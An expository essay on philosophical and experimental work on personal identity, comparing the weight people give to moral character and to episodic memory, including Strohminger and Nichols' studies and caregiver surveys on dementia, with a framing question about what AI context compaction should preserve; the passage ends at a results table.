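# Moral character and episodic memory in judgments of personal identity, and what they imply for AI context compaction

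## Personal identity, memory and an AI agent's context

Philosophers and psychologists who study personal identity ask what makes someone the same person over time and how people judge whether someone is. People usually judge that a loss of moral character changes who someone is more than a loss of memory does. Psychologists found this pattern in experiments with imagined patients, and relatives of people with dementia have given answers that suggest the same pattern.

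The finding raises a practical question about AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software that runs it replaces older text with a shorter summary. Developers call this step compaction, and it leaves some information out. If people care more about one another's character than about one another's memories, should the summary keep whatever shapes the agent's conduct and drop the record of events?

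### One individual or a similar one

The word "same" has two meanings that people mix up in ordinary talk. It can mean similarity, which philosophers also call qualitative identity, or numerical identity, which is being one and the same individual. Identical twins may share a face, a voice and a taste in music, but they are still two people, so they have qualitative identity without numerical identity.

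A person can also stay numerically the same while her qualities change. When a friend comes back from a year abroad bitter and withdrawn, you say that she is not the same person, but you mean that her character has changed, not that someone else has come back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), change in general seems to involve a thing staying numerically identical while its qualities differ from one time to another. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives the example of a white billiard ball that someone paints red. It is still the same ball, though no longer exactly as it was.

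The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* treats all talk of "a different person" like the friend's case. On its view, asking whether someone is still the person she was assumes that she still exists and asks what sort of person she now is. Parfit reads the everyday remark in the same way, but also mentions a view on which some qualitative changes are so deep that they end numerical identity. The earlier person would then have ceased to exist, and someone else would be there instead. Researchers still dispute whether people who answer "not the same person" in experiments mean that someone has changed or that the earlier person no longer exists.

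### Locke's view and Reid's officer

The modern debate starts with the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*. Locke distinguished the man from the person. In his view, a man is a living human animal, and he stays the same man just as an oak stays the same oak while its matter changes. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. Consciousness makes someone the same person over time, and their identity reaches as far back as their consciousness of past actions and thoughts.

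In Locke's best-known case, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body, bringing with it the consciousness of the prince's past life. Locke thought everyone could see that the man in the cobbler's body would be the same person as the prince and answerable only for what the prince did, though the neighbours would take him for the same cobbler.

Being answerable for one's acts is central to Locke's theory. He treats "person" as a forensic term, a word for assigning actions and what they deserve. He argues that if Socrates asleep had thoughts of which Socrates awake was never conscious, punishing the waking Socrates for them would be as unjust as punishing one twin for what the other did, just because they look alike.

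Locke accepted the theory's awkward consequence that someone who permanently forgets part of his life is the same man who lived it but not the same person. He claimed support from the law, which did not punish a man when sane for what he had done when mad, and from the English habit of saying that someone is "not himself". Drunkenness was a harder case, because courts do punish a drunkard for acts he cannot recall. Locke explained that a court can prove the act but cannot check whether he has really forgotten it.

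Later philosophers boiled this down to a memory criterion: a person now is the same as a person in the past if, and only if, one of them can remember an experience of the other. (Whether Locke himself held exactly that is uncertain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.)

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the most famous objection to the memory criterion. *The Lockean Memory Theory of Personal Identity* quotes it as the Brave Officer Paradox. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has entirely forgotten the flogging. By the memory criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the general is the boy. But the general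 remembers nothing of what the boy went through, so the same criterion also implies that he is not the boy, which is a contradiction.

Reid concluded that the theory had mistaken evidence of identity for identity itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, he held that my memory of my graduation lets me know that I was there but doesn't make me the person who was there. He took identity to be simple, meaning that it can't be analyzed in other terms.

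Using memory as a test of personal identity may also be circular. People can seem to remember experiences they never had, and an apparent memory counts as genuine only if the experience was theirs. So it seems we must already know whether the person remembering is the person who had the experience before we can apply the test. Defenders of psychological theories usually answer with "quasi-memory", which Shoemaker and Tobia, in *Personal Identity*, explain as a memory caused by the remembered experience, whoever had it.

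### Parfit's links and chains

Parfit kept Locke's idea but revised it in two ways. First, he counted more than memories of experiences as direct links between a mind at two times. An intention that the person later carries out is also a link, as is a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature that persists. Second, he allowed links to form chains. The general does not remember the flogging, but he is linked to the officer, who is linked to the boy.

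Parfit defined two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of particular direct psychological links. It comes in degrees, since a person today might have several thousand links to themselves yesterday, or only one. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of *strong* connectedness. Parfit thought that no one could say precisely how many links make connectedness strong, but he proposed that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

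Invented numbers show how much the two relations can differ. Suppose 1,000 links between one day and the next is normal, which sets the threshold at 500, and each further day back removes 1% of the remaining links. Every step from one day to the next is well above the threshold, so continuity is unbroken however long the person lives. But direct connectedness falls below 500 links after about ten weeks, and only about 26 links remain after a year. Only continuity is transitive, so only continuity can serve as a criterion of identity, and the officer is no longer a problem.

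Chains are not quite sufficient, because Parfit's full criterion also requires that the continuity have the right kind of cause and that it not branch. Versions of the criterion differ on which causes count, and the narrowest allows only normal ones. On that version, a person's character can change radically without any break in continuity if the change comes from growing older, from experience or from the person's own efforts. A radical and unwanted change caused by direct tampering with the brain would break the continuity of character.

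The ban on branching addresses a case in which surgeons move the two halves of your brain into two empty heads, and two people wake up, each continuous with you. You cannot be both of them, and on the usual solution you are neither. Yet if only one half had survived, you would have survived with it, and it is hard to see why the survival of the other half as well should be as bad as death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the interest in what matters in survival to this result.

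Parfit's answer was that we have reason to care about connectedness and continuity, and that identity is not what matters. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) explains that Parfit named the combination Relation R. Parfit argued for this view with an imagined series of operations. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of a patient's cells, and the patient wakes up with a new liking for acting and a few of Greta Garbo's memories. In the most extreme, they destroy the patient's brain and body and build a replica of Garbo, who is plainly not the patient. Somewhere along the series the patient stops being the same person, but neighbouring cases differ only trivially, so any sharp line would be arbitrary, and an arbitrary line cannot mark the difference between survival and death. Of the two relations, Parfit thought connectedness the more important, in theory and in practice.

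This does not settle which psychological links matter most. The threshold for strong connectedness depends on the number of links, and it is not obvious how to count them. If lifelong honesty counts as one link, and so does remembering this morning's coffee, then memories would far outnumber traits, and severe amnesia should seem a greater threat to identity than the loss of a conscience. Locke had denied that a person could survive complete amnesia, but Parfit thought the other psychological continuities were enough. Philosophers who share this general approach still disagree about which mental features must persist for someone to remain the same person.

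In *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders*, Tesink (2025) uses Parfit's account to ask whether an offender still deserves a full sentence after doctors have altered the offender's brain. Tesink argues that the treatment removes more connectedness the more central the altered traits are to the offender's identity, and that passing moods and preferences count for little. That is plausible, but it needs an independent account of which traits are central. The experiments on moral character and memory offer one answer by showing which traits ordinary people treat as central, though a philosopher may still say that ordinary people are wrong.

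### Kinds of memory and kinds of trait

"Memory" covers several abilities, and a person can lose one and keep the others. Episodic memory is memory of events one has lived through, such as one's tenth birthday party. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses grammar to distinguish the two. Many people today can truthfully say "I remember *that* Napoleon was defeated at Waterloo", but nobody can truthfully say "I remember Napoleon *being* defeated", because nobody alive was there. Procedural memory is memory of skills, such as riding a bicycle. A person can be fluent in a skill without being able to write instructions for it, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* attributes to separate systems in the brain.

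Knowing about one's own past is not enough for episodic memory. Most adults know that they had a third birthday but recall nothing of it. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked out in a fall. The climber's companion shouted something just before the fall, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but he isn't remembering the event, because his apparent memory comes from the companion's report. Parfit also notes that most amnesiacs lose memories of particular experiences and some facts about their own lives, but keep other facts and still know how to speak or swim. So when an experimenter tells people that a man has "lost his memory", what their judgments about his identity show depends a good deal on which kinds of memory they think he has lost.

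We also need to divide traits into moral character and non-moral personality. Moral character consists of lasting dispositions such as honesty, compassion and loyalty. Non-moral personality includes humour, sociability, shyness, and a love of noise or of order. The distinction is blurry, and real changes tend to involve both kinds of trait. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron rod through his brain. Shoemaker and Tobia retell the usual story, which they say may be partly myth: a hard-working, quiet and responsible man became coarse and profane, his employers would not take him back, and his friends said that he was "no longer Gage". Responsibility is a moral trait, quietness is not, and swearing could be either. We cannot tell from the story alone which change his friends were reacting to, but an experimenter can change one trait and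 leave the rest alone.

### Context, weights and compaction

An agent's context is the text that its language model can read at a given moment: the instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, and any notes. Every model has a maximum context length. Text outside the context has no effect on the model's next output unless something brings it back in, for example when the agent reopens a file.

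The weights are the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. The model's general knowledge, skills and habits of conduct come largely from them. The same weights usually serve many conversations at once, and an ordinary conversation does not change them.

Compaction replaces much of an agent's context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. The model's weights don't change, so the same model continues from a different and much shorter text.

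### Three separate questions

Using people's judgments about amnesiacs to decide what a context summary should contain requires answering three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Psychology experiments can establish how people judge personal identity, but what identity consists in is a philosophical question that popular opinion can't settle. If Reid was right, people would be mistaken to equate identity with memory even if everyone did so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with fingerprints, which are good evidence that the accused is the culprit but don't make him the culprit.

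What is worth preserving is a practical question, and the answer depends on the purpose. Parfit separated this question from the question of identity in humans, and the two may be even less connected for an AI agent. A file's location has no bearing on who or what the agent is, but losing it could ruin a day's work. A standing instruction, a user's rule meant to hold for all later steps, may take up only three words in a very long context, such as "ask before deleting". The user will want it to survive whether or not anyone thinks the agent's identity depends on it.

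## Experiments that remove one part of an imagined person's mind

The first experiments on how people judge identity seemed to support Locke. In 2005 Blok, Newman and Rips told people a story in which doctors move the brain of a man called Jim into a new body and destroy his old one. Jim's memories survive the transplant in one version of the story but not in the other. Everett, Skorburg and Livingston report in *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I* that participants called the recipient "still Jim" when he had Jim's memories and tended to deny it when he lacked them. Rips and colleagues later used a story in which the brain of a man called Jack ends up in a robot. Tierney, Howard and colleagues report in *How Many of Us are There?* that people again tended to say it was still Jack only if the brain had kept Jack's memories.

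In *Intuitions about personal identity*, Nichols and Bruno (2010) asked participants what a future person would need in order to be the same person as them. More than 70% named psychological factors such as memory or personality traits. More than 80% of all participants then rejected the claim that a future person could be you without having any of your memories.

But they got a very different answer with a story adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In it, surgeons are about to permanently erase your distinctive thoughts, memories and personality traits, and doctors will then give you a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that they would feel the pain, even though by the 80% standard they would no longer exist. Nichols and Bruno concluded that framing affects people's answers, but that the emphasis on psychological characteristics mostly persists across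 framings.

These studies show that people care about memory, but they didn't compare memory with any other part of the mind. Perhaps people would have been just as reluctant to call a man "still Jim" if he had lost his sense of humour, his ambitions or his conscience. Blok, Newman and Rips also didn't specify which kinds of memory Jim had lost.

### One patient, five outcomes

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, made the missing comparison between parts of the mind. They favoured the essential-moral-self hypothesis, that people treat moral capacities as the part of the mind most central to identity. Other views lead to different predictions. If people simply track how much a mind has changed, damage to perception or basic thinking should matter most, because it disrupts nearly everything a person does. If people care about what makes someone distinctive, memories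 and preferences should matter most, since no two people share the same set. A philosopher in Locke's tradition would expect autobiographical memory to matter most, because it ties a life together.

In the first study, 148 Americans recruited online each read one of five versions of a story. In 2049, Jim, an accountant in Chicago, suffers a severe head injury in a car crash. Doctors replace the damaged parts of his brain with stock tissue, destroy the damaged tissue, and check that the patient is alive and functioning. They then run psychological tests, and the versions differ only in what the tests reveal. Participants rated how far they agreed that the recipient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral. A higher score means a greater loss of identity.

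| What the recipient has lost | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| All memory of events before the accident | 3.7 |
| All desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

Object blindness is a crippling disability, but it changed the score only slightly, and the difference from the unchanged patient was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that people judge only by how disruptive the change is. Losing every memory or every desire had a larger effect, and losing one's conscience had the largest. The story describes the man without a conscience as unable to judge right from wrong or to be moved by the suffering of others, so his loss involves both judgment and feeling.

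In the amnesia version, Jim remembers nothing from before the accident, so on Locke's view he should no longer be the same person. Yet the average answer was 3.7, slightly on the "still Jim" side of the neutral midpoint of 4. About 30 people read each version, so a difference that small could easily be chance. People were closer to undecided about the amnesiac than to judging him the same man. Only the man without a conscience scored above the midpoint, on the "not Jim" side.

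Nichols and Bruno had found that 80% of participants said a future self would need some of their memories. The difference between that result and this one seems to come more from the form of the question than from whom people were judging. Nichols and Bruno asked in the abstract what was required, whereas Strohminger and Nichols described a particular patient and let people answer by degrees. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people may judge themselves and others by different rules. You would notice the loss of your own past more than your friends would, because what they value in you might still be there. But when Everett and colleagues reviewed the later research, they found little sign that the ranking of morality over memory depends on whether people are judging themselves or somebody else.

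Individual answers also varied a lot around the averages. Strohminger later gave the original figures to Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, who report in *One—But Not the Same* that the standard deviation for the lost conscience was 2.03, which is very wide on a seven-point scale. The average answers for lost conscience and lost memory differed by 0.58 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the conscience story would report a greater loss of identity than a randomly chosen reader of the memory story about two times in three.

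Participants also explained their answers, and three coders who didn't know the purpose of the study sorted the explanations. In the conscience version, 61% of participants said that morality itself gives a person his identity. Only 34% of those who read about amnesia said the same of memory, and 23% of those who read about the loss of desires said it of desires. One participant based memory's importance on its effect on character, reasoning that the amnesiac could not be Jim because he would have a different character or personality without anything he had learned growing up.

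Strohminger and Nichols interpret these percentages as evidence that people treat morality as the ultimate explanation of identity and the other faculties as less basic. The percentages fit the ratings, though the comparison is slightly biased against memory because people who thought the amnesiac was still Jim had less reason to write that memory makes a person who he is.

### Sixty-two pills

The transplant study treated each faculty as a single unit. To study the traits within each faculty, Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 other Americans to imagine pills that each permanently remove one trait and affect nothing else. Participants rated 62 pills on a slider from 0% (the person is the same as before) to 100% (the person is completely different now).

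Five coders, again unaware of the purpose, sorted the traits into categories, and a trait counted only if at least four of them agreed. Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality traits 51.8%, desires and preferences 40.4%, memories 39.2% and perception 37.7%. The difference between moral traits and each of the other categories was statistically significant. Personality traits also scored well above memories, which scored about the same as perceptual abilities such as smelling or seeing colour.

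Seven of the twelve moral traits these pills remove are faults, such as criminality, cowardice and being a jerk, so losing them would usually be an improvement. The pill that removes psychopathy got the highest score in the moral category, 73.6%. The seven faults average 62.4%, against 58.2% for the five more desirable traits, which include empathy and politeness. Participants were therefore not responding only to a good person becoming bad.

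The 39.2% average for memory understates the weight people give to episodic memory, because only three of the six items it covers are episodic memories. The other three are knowledge of mathematics, playing the piano and riding a bicycle, which are general knowledge or skills. The episodic memories average 46.9%, and the other three items average 31.5%.

Even within episodic memory the spread is enormous, as a selection of the scores shows.

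| What the pill removes | Mean change to the person |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 73.6% |
| The ability to recognise loved ones | 69.0% |
| Traumatic memories | 65.5% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53.4% |
| Knowledge of mathematics | 44.5% |
| Nearsightedness | 32.0% |
| Knowing how to play the piano | 29.5% |
| Memories of commuting to work | 21.7% |
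| Knowing how to ride a bicycle | 20.4% |
| The ability to recognise celebrities | 18.9% |

Traumatic memories score higher than ten of the twelve moral traits, including empathy. Memories of commuting score lower than nearsightedness, and participants thought that a person could lose all of them and hardly change. A simple count of Parfit's links does not easily explain this, since commuting might fill thousands of hours of a working life and would supply a great many links.

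### Why some memories matter more

Strohminger and Nichols think that people value memories for the relationships they sustain. Memories of time with one's parents are part of a bond with them, while memories of the drive to work usually connect us to nobody. Their best evidence is a pair of items about recognition. Participants rated the change at 18.9% when a person couldn't recognise celebrities and at 69.0% when a person couldn't recognise loved ones. The deficit is of the same kind in both cases, so the difference must come from whom the person fails to recognise.

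The recognition items are strong evidence that relationships matter, but they don't show that relationships explain the whole ranking of memories. A traumatic memory, such as one of a fire or an earthquake, need not involve anyone close to you. Traumatic and cherished memories both involve strong emotion, and both may have shaped the person who has them. Commuting is usually dull as well as unsociable. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to compare, say, a thrilling solo climb with an unremarkable lunch with one's sister, and the list has no such pair.

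The importance of relationships is also weak support for the *moral* self. Strohminger and Nichols write of a "socio-moral core", and say that memories matter because they connect us to it. But recognising your mother isn't a moral trait as honesty is, since you could recognise her and still treat her badly. They explain other high scores similarly. The ability to feel pain scored 57.6%, far above the other perceptual items, and they suggest that this is because pain is linked to moral status. Homosexuality scored 58.1% among the desires, and they point out that some participants may have seen it as a moral matter, though none of the coders did. Each suggestion is reasonable, but together they make the hypothesis hard to refute, because nearly anything people care about has some connection to social life.

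It is safer to conclude only that people give moral traits a high and fairly even weight, while the weight they give memories depends on content. Even politeness scored 56.4%, and the lowest-scoring moral trait, religious piety, scored 52.1%. Memories ranged from about 20% to about 65%.

### Souls, reincarnation and an old friend

Strohminger and Nichols then tested whether the ranking would hold in a different story. They asked 318 Americans to imagine that a man's soul had moved into a new body with none of his original traits, and to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each of 66 traits would transfer with the soul. Moral traits averaged 4.73, memories 4.21, desires and preferences 4.14, perceptual traits 2.36 and bodily traits 2.19. Participants ranked the categories in the same order whether or not they believed in souls.

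Memory came much closer to morality here than it did with the pills, and some preferences scored higher than some moral traits. People thought a wish to eat healthily was slightly more likely to travel with the soul than a habit of stealing. Fingerprints scored lowest, at 1.61. They are among the most distinctive human features, so a trait can identify someone very well without seeming to make him who he is, much as Reid said of memory.

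In the reincarnation study, Strohminger and Nichols told 118 Americans that someone had been reborn with his "true self" intact, and asked which of two traits, one moral and one non-moral, was more likely to have survived. Participants picked honesty in 89.0% of the trials that included it, and messiness in 5.9% of the trials that included it. They picked the lowest-scoring moral trait, wholesomeness, 58.5% of the time, and the highest-scoring non-moral trait, creativity, 46.6% of the time. People weren't simply choosing the traits they admire, since intelligence and creativity had earlier been rated more desirable than compassion and wholesomeness. None of the pairs included a memory, so the study can't show whether memory or moral character matters more to identity.

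In the last study, which involved nothing supernatural, 79 Americans imagined meeting a friend they had known at 25 and had not seen for 40 years. They rated 56 changes in the friend from 0% (no impact on his true self) to 100% (complete alteration of it). Moral changes averaged 62.3%, personality changes 45.3%, changes in basic cognition 38.1% and memory changes 36.1%. The lowest-rated moral change, becoming humble, scored 54.3%, more than any non-moral change. The order of the memory changes was similar to that in the earlier studies, with faded childhood memories at 48.5%, forgotten calculus at 25.1% and forgetting how to ride a bicycle at 22.2%.

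Strohminger and Nichols used this study to check a possible flaw in the others. Most people expect the old to forget things, but few expect a kind friend to turn cruel. If moral change stands out only because it is unusual, any rare change should seem to threaten identity. They therefore asked the same participants how common each change was. The rarer people thought a change was, the less they thought it altered the true self, so rarity can't explain why moral change seems to matter so much.

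### What "aside from this" assumes

In the transplant story, each description of a loss ends with the statement that "aside from this, he thinks and acts the same way" as before. The version with no loss omits "aside from this". Each pill is likewise described as altering only one part of the mind.

The clause is meant to keep readers from imagining other changes. If they were told only that Jim had lost his memories, they might imagine a frightened, suspicious man who no longer loved his wife, and their answers would mix the effects of amnesia with the effects of a changed personality. With the clause, readers should imagine an amnesiac who is as honest and kind as before, and a man without a conscience who still has all his memories. The experiment can then compare the loss of one faculty with the loss of another.

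The amnesiac cannot remember his wedding, so he can hardly greet his wife as he did before. An accountant who remembers nothing from before the accident may not know which clients he has or what he promised them. He might be as disposed as ever to keep a promise and still break it because he doesn't know he made it. The man without desires is even harder to imagine, since somebody who wants nothing would surely not go on acting the same way. Readers have to fill in these details for themselves, and the experimenters cannot know how each reader did it.

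If a reader accepts the clause, her answer shows how much memory loss matters when character stays intact. Because unchanged behavior is an assumption of the story, the score of 3.7 can't be evidence that someone would behave the same after losing his memories. It also doesn't show how much the loss would matter if he behaved differently because of it.

Other readers evidently did not accept the clause. The participant who thought that an amnesiac would have a different character was contradicting the story. Answers like that raise the amnesia score because of an imagined change in character, so memory loss itself may contribute even less than the average suggests. Readers can also inflate the score for loss of conscience if they imagine the man going on to lie to his family and rob his employer. Without asking participants what they imagined, we can't say which score this inflates more.

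### Unequal losses and a chosen list

The comparison between morality and memory also depends on how much of each the experimenters remove. In the transplant study the amounts are at least roughly parallel, because one man loses his whole conscience and another loses every memory from before the accident. The pills are less evenly matched. One removes all of a person's empathy, while another removes only the memories of time with his parents, and no pill on the published list removes a whole life's memories. The old friend might have become cruel, but the most severe change to his memory was that his childhood memories had faded.

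Psychologists have no common unit for moral traits and memories, so it is not obvious how many memories a person would have to lose to equal the loss of a lifelong disposition to tell the truth. The transplant study, which has the fewest traits, is therefore the fairest test of moral character as a whole against episodic memory as a whole. The pill study is better for comparing one memory with another.

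The average for each category also depends on which items it includes. Strohminger and Nichols say that they aimed for a relatively representative sample of mental capacities, but there is no complete list to sample from. Without commuting and cycling, the memory average in the pill study rises from 39.2% to 48.2%. With only traumatic memories and time with parents, it reaches 59.5%, almost level with morality. The moral items include extremes such as psychopathy and paedophilia, but even politeness scored high, which suggests that the extremes alone didn't produce the result.

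Participants in the pill study also rated every trait on one page, where they could see and compare the scores. This makes it easy to see how people rank the traits, but it may encourage them to mark down anything that looks trivial beside psychopathy. Losing one's enjoyment of rock music scored only 29.3%. *The Aesthetic Self*, a set of experiments on taste in music and art, instead showed each participant a single change, and first asked how important that part of life was to them so that they would imagine the change more vividly. Under those conditions, changes in aesthetic taste played a role in identity similar to that of moral changes. The question about importance may have contributed to this result, since it prompts people to think about why they care. Even so, a trait that looks minor on a long list can look central when people consider it alone, and the same may be true of a memory.

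The transplant study avoids this problem because each participant read about only one loss. But its groups were small and opinions within them varied widely, so it also gives the clearest reason not to treat "morality beats memory" as a law.

### Other participants and other versions

The participants in all five studies were Americans who took part online, with median ages between 26 and 33. Americans might well have a particular picture of the self, perhaps rooted in the Christian idea of the soul. Strohminger's *Identity Is Essentially Moral* summarizes later work elsewhere. Hindus in India consistently thought that moral traits were more likely than other mental traits to travel with a soul. So did Tibetan Buddhists, whose religion expressly denies that the self exists. These groups are a good test because their official doctrines differ so much from one another and from those of most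 Americans.

The finding from the soul story holds across cultures, but it can't establish that Tibetans or Indians would give the same answers about Jim's transplant. Participants judged what a soul would carry rather than whether a patient was still himself. Among Americans, the story had also produced a much narrower gap between moral traits and memories than the pills did.

According to Strohminger, children aged eight to ten thought that a pill would change a person more if it altered moral beliefs that everybody shares than if it altered other beliefs or preferences. This suggests that the emphasis on morality starts early. It doesn't show how children would rank the loss of a memory, though, because the comparison covered only beliefs and preferences.

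People who score high in psychopathy, however, give morality less weight when they judge someone else's identity. Strohminger writes that this was the only time she had failed to find the effect. She suggests that people may judge others' identity by whatever they themselves value most. If so, the ranking reflects the judges' priorities as much as anything about the person they are judging.

Strohminger also doubts that these experiments can show what amnesia would be like for the person who has it. Participants asked about themselves are predicting how they would feel, and they might be wrong. A mild or moderate loss of memory may leave people feeling much the same, while a total loss might make them feel like someone else. It is hard to find out from real amnesiacs, because people need to remember how they used to be to say how much they have changed.

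In *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, Feldman and Wong (2025) report that they successfully replicated the original work and extended it by comparing morality with ideology and religion. Results from transplant stories have been less uniform. In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu asked people to imagine that their own partner had swapped brains with a stranger and had then lost either all memories or all moral conscience. In their first study, losing conscience again had a greater effect than losing memories, but they describe their results overall as surprisingly mixed. When Schwenkler and colleagues reran three versions of Jim's story with slightly different wording, lost conscience again scored higher than lost memory, but the gap was less than half the original and not statistically significant.

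## What caregivers report in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease

In the stories about Jim, he loses one faculty and otherwise stays the same. Brain disease rarely affects only one faculty, and a patient may lose words, tact and the names of her grandchildren within the same few years. But her relatives knew her before she fell ill, and they don't have to imagine what she is like now.

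### Why compare these diseases

Frontotemporal dementia (FTD) is a group of diseases that damage the frontal and temporal lobes of the brain. In its behavioural form, a patient's conduct and feelings often change before memory fails. *Who am I?* (El Haj, Kapogiannis and Boutoleau-Bretonnière, 2022) lists the diagnostic criteria. The patient must show at least three of six features: disinhibition, apathy, loss of sympathy or empathy, repetitive or compulsive behaviour, changes in eating, and trouble with planning and self-control. The patient must also have difficulty with daily activities, and brain scans must suggest shrinkage in the affected regions. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, about half of FTD patients behave in sociopathic ways, while their memory remains relatively intact.

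Alzheimer's disease, the most common dementia, usually shows the opposite pattern, in which memory fails but social conduct is better preserved. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* supports this contrast with a decision task in which patients with behavioural FTD were less reluctant to harm other people than Alzheimer's patients were. They were also less reluctant to harm themselves, so they may have lost more than concern for others.

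A systematic review, *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, describes a study that compared 26 FTD patients, 26 Alzheimer's patients and 26 healthy people. All three groups still knew the moral norms, but the FTD patients had particular trouble with quick, emotional moral judgments. So FTD may damage moral feeling more than moral knowledge, whereas the man without a conscience in the transplant story lost both.

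Relatives should find FTD patients more changed than Alzheimer's patients if people care most about character, and less changed if people care most about memory.

But the contrast between the diseases is only a matter of degree. El Haj and colleagues tested 13 FTD patients, who recalled about 6 of 16 words on average, while healthy people of the same age recalled about 11. Van der Linden, Casaletto and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-morbid personality and personality changes in patients with the behavioral variant of Alzheimer's disease* that some Alzheimer's patients have an atypical form that looks much like behavioural FTD in the clinic. So a difference between the two diagnoses can't show by itself which symptom caused it.

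Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) serves as a control for the possibility that relatives might feel a person has changed simply because he is gravely ill and depends on them. ALS patients lose control of their muscles and have difficulty speaking, swallowing and breathing, but their minds often stay largely intact. If illness and dependence were enough to make someone seem a different person, ALS patients should seem as changed as patients with FTD or Alzheimer's. The control isn't perfect, because many ALS patients also meet the criteria for FTD. This would make the ALS group seem more changed, and the differences between the groups look smaller.

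### What 248 relatives answered

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) made this three-way comparison in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*. They recruited friends and relatives of patients through online support groups. Of the 248 people who completed the survey, 76 described someone with FTD, 114 someone with Alzheimer's and 58 someone with ALS. Another 66 started the survey but did not finish it. About three-quarters were describing a spouse or partner, and 79% saw the patient every day. On average, they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

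Four questions were about identity, and a fifth was about how much the illness had impaired daily functioning. Lower scores on the first two questions in the table, and higher scores on the next two, mean a greater loss of identity.

| Question and scale | ALS | Alzheimer's | FTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1–5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
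| How deep are the changes? (0–100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How impaired is daily functioning? (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

FTD patients seemed the most changed on all four identity questions, and ALS patients the least. Strohminger and Nichols averaged the four answers and compared the groups using Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The gap was 0.45 between FTD and Alzheimer's, 1.05 between Alzheimer's and ALS, and 1.54 between FTD and ALS.

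FTD does more damage to perceived identity than Alzheimer's on average, but the groups overlap. If the ratings in every group follow a bell curve of the same width, a randomly chosen FTD patient would seem more changed than a randomly chosen Alzheimer's patient about 62% of the time. An Alzheimer's patient would seem more changed than an ALS patient about 77% of the time, and an FTD patient would seem more changed than an ALS patient about 86% of the time.

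The average ratings for Alzheimer's are also much closer to those for FTD than to those for ALS. On the question about whether the patient is still the same person underneath, the average is 0.85 points lower for Alzheimer's than for ALS, and 1.23 points lower for FTD. On each of the four questions, the Alzheimer's average is at least two-thirds of the way from the ALS average to the FTD average. An article in Scientific American described the change in Alzheimer's as "minor", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The article also reported no significant change in how relatives saw ALS patients, but nobody had rated the patients before they fell ill, and relatives of ALS patients rated the depth of the changes at 54 out of 100.

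If relatives judged identity only by moral character, and Alzheimer's didn't change moral character, the identity change they report in Alzheimer's patients would be much closer to that reported in ALS patients. So either relatives also care about memory or some other cognitive ability, or they think Alzheimer's changes moral character too.

The scores for daily functioning were similar in the three groups, so FTD patients did not seem more changed just because they were more disabled. This control is less useful for the comparison with ALS, because the scores may not separate physical from mental disability. Relatives could give the same score to a patient who can't dress because his hands don't work and to one who no longer knows how.

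### Separating the symptoms

To find out which changes mattered, Strohminger and Nichols also asked relatives to rate symptoms such as memory loss and depression from "none" to "severe" or "complete". Relatives then rated how much each of 64 traits had changed in the patient since the disease began, from "much less" to "much more".

In an earlier survey, 113 people rated how closely each trait relates to morality. The analysis used the 15 highest-rated traits as moral traits, including honesty, loyalty, mercy, compassion and humility, and the 15 lowest-rated as personality traits, including curiosity, intelligence, sociability, energy and humour.

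They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several influences at once. The model combines the 15 moral ratings into one underlying variable for moral change, the 15 personality ratings into another for personality change, and the four identity questions into a third for perceived identity change. It then estimates a standardised coefficient for each kind of change, which measures how well that change predicts perceived identity change when the others are held constant. A coefficient of 0.73 for moral change means that if two patients differ by one standard deviation in moral change and are alike on everything else in the model, their perceived identity change will differ by 0.73 standard deviations on average.

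| Predictor | Coefficient | *p* value |
|---|---|---|
| Moral change | 0.73 | below 0.001 |
| Language loss (aphasia) | 0.15 | 0.010 |
| Depression | 0.03 | 0.504 |
| Personality change | −0.01 | 0.958 |
| Duration of the disease | −0.02 | 0.770 |
| Memory loss (amnesia) | −0.03 | 0.627 |
| Trouble carrying out movements (apraxia) | −0.10 | 0.056 |

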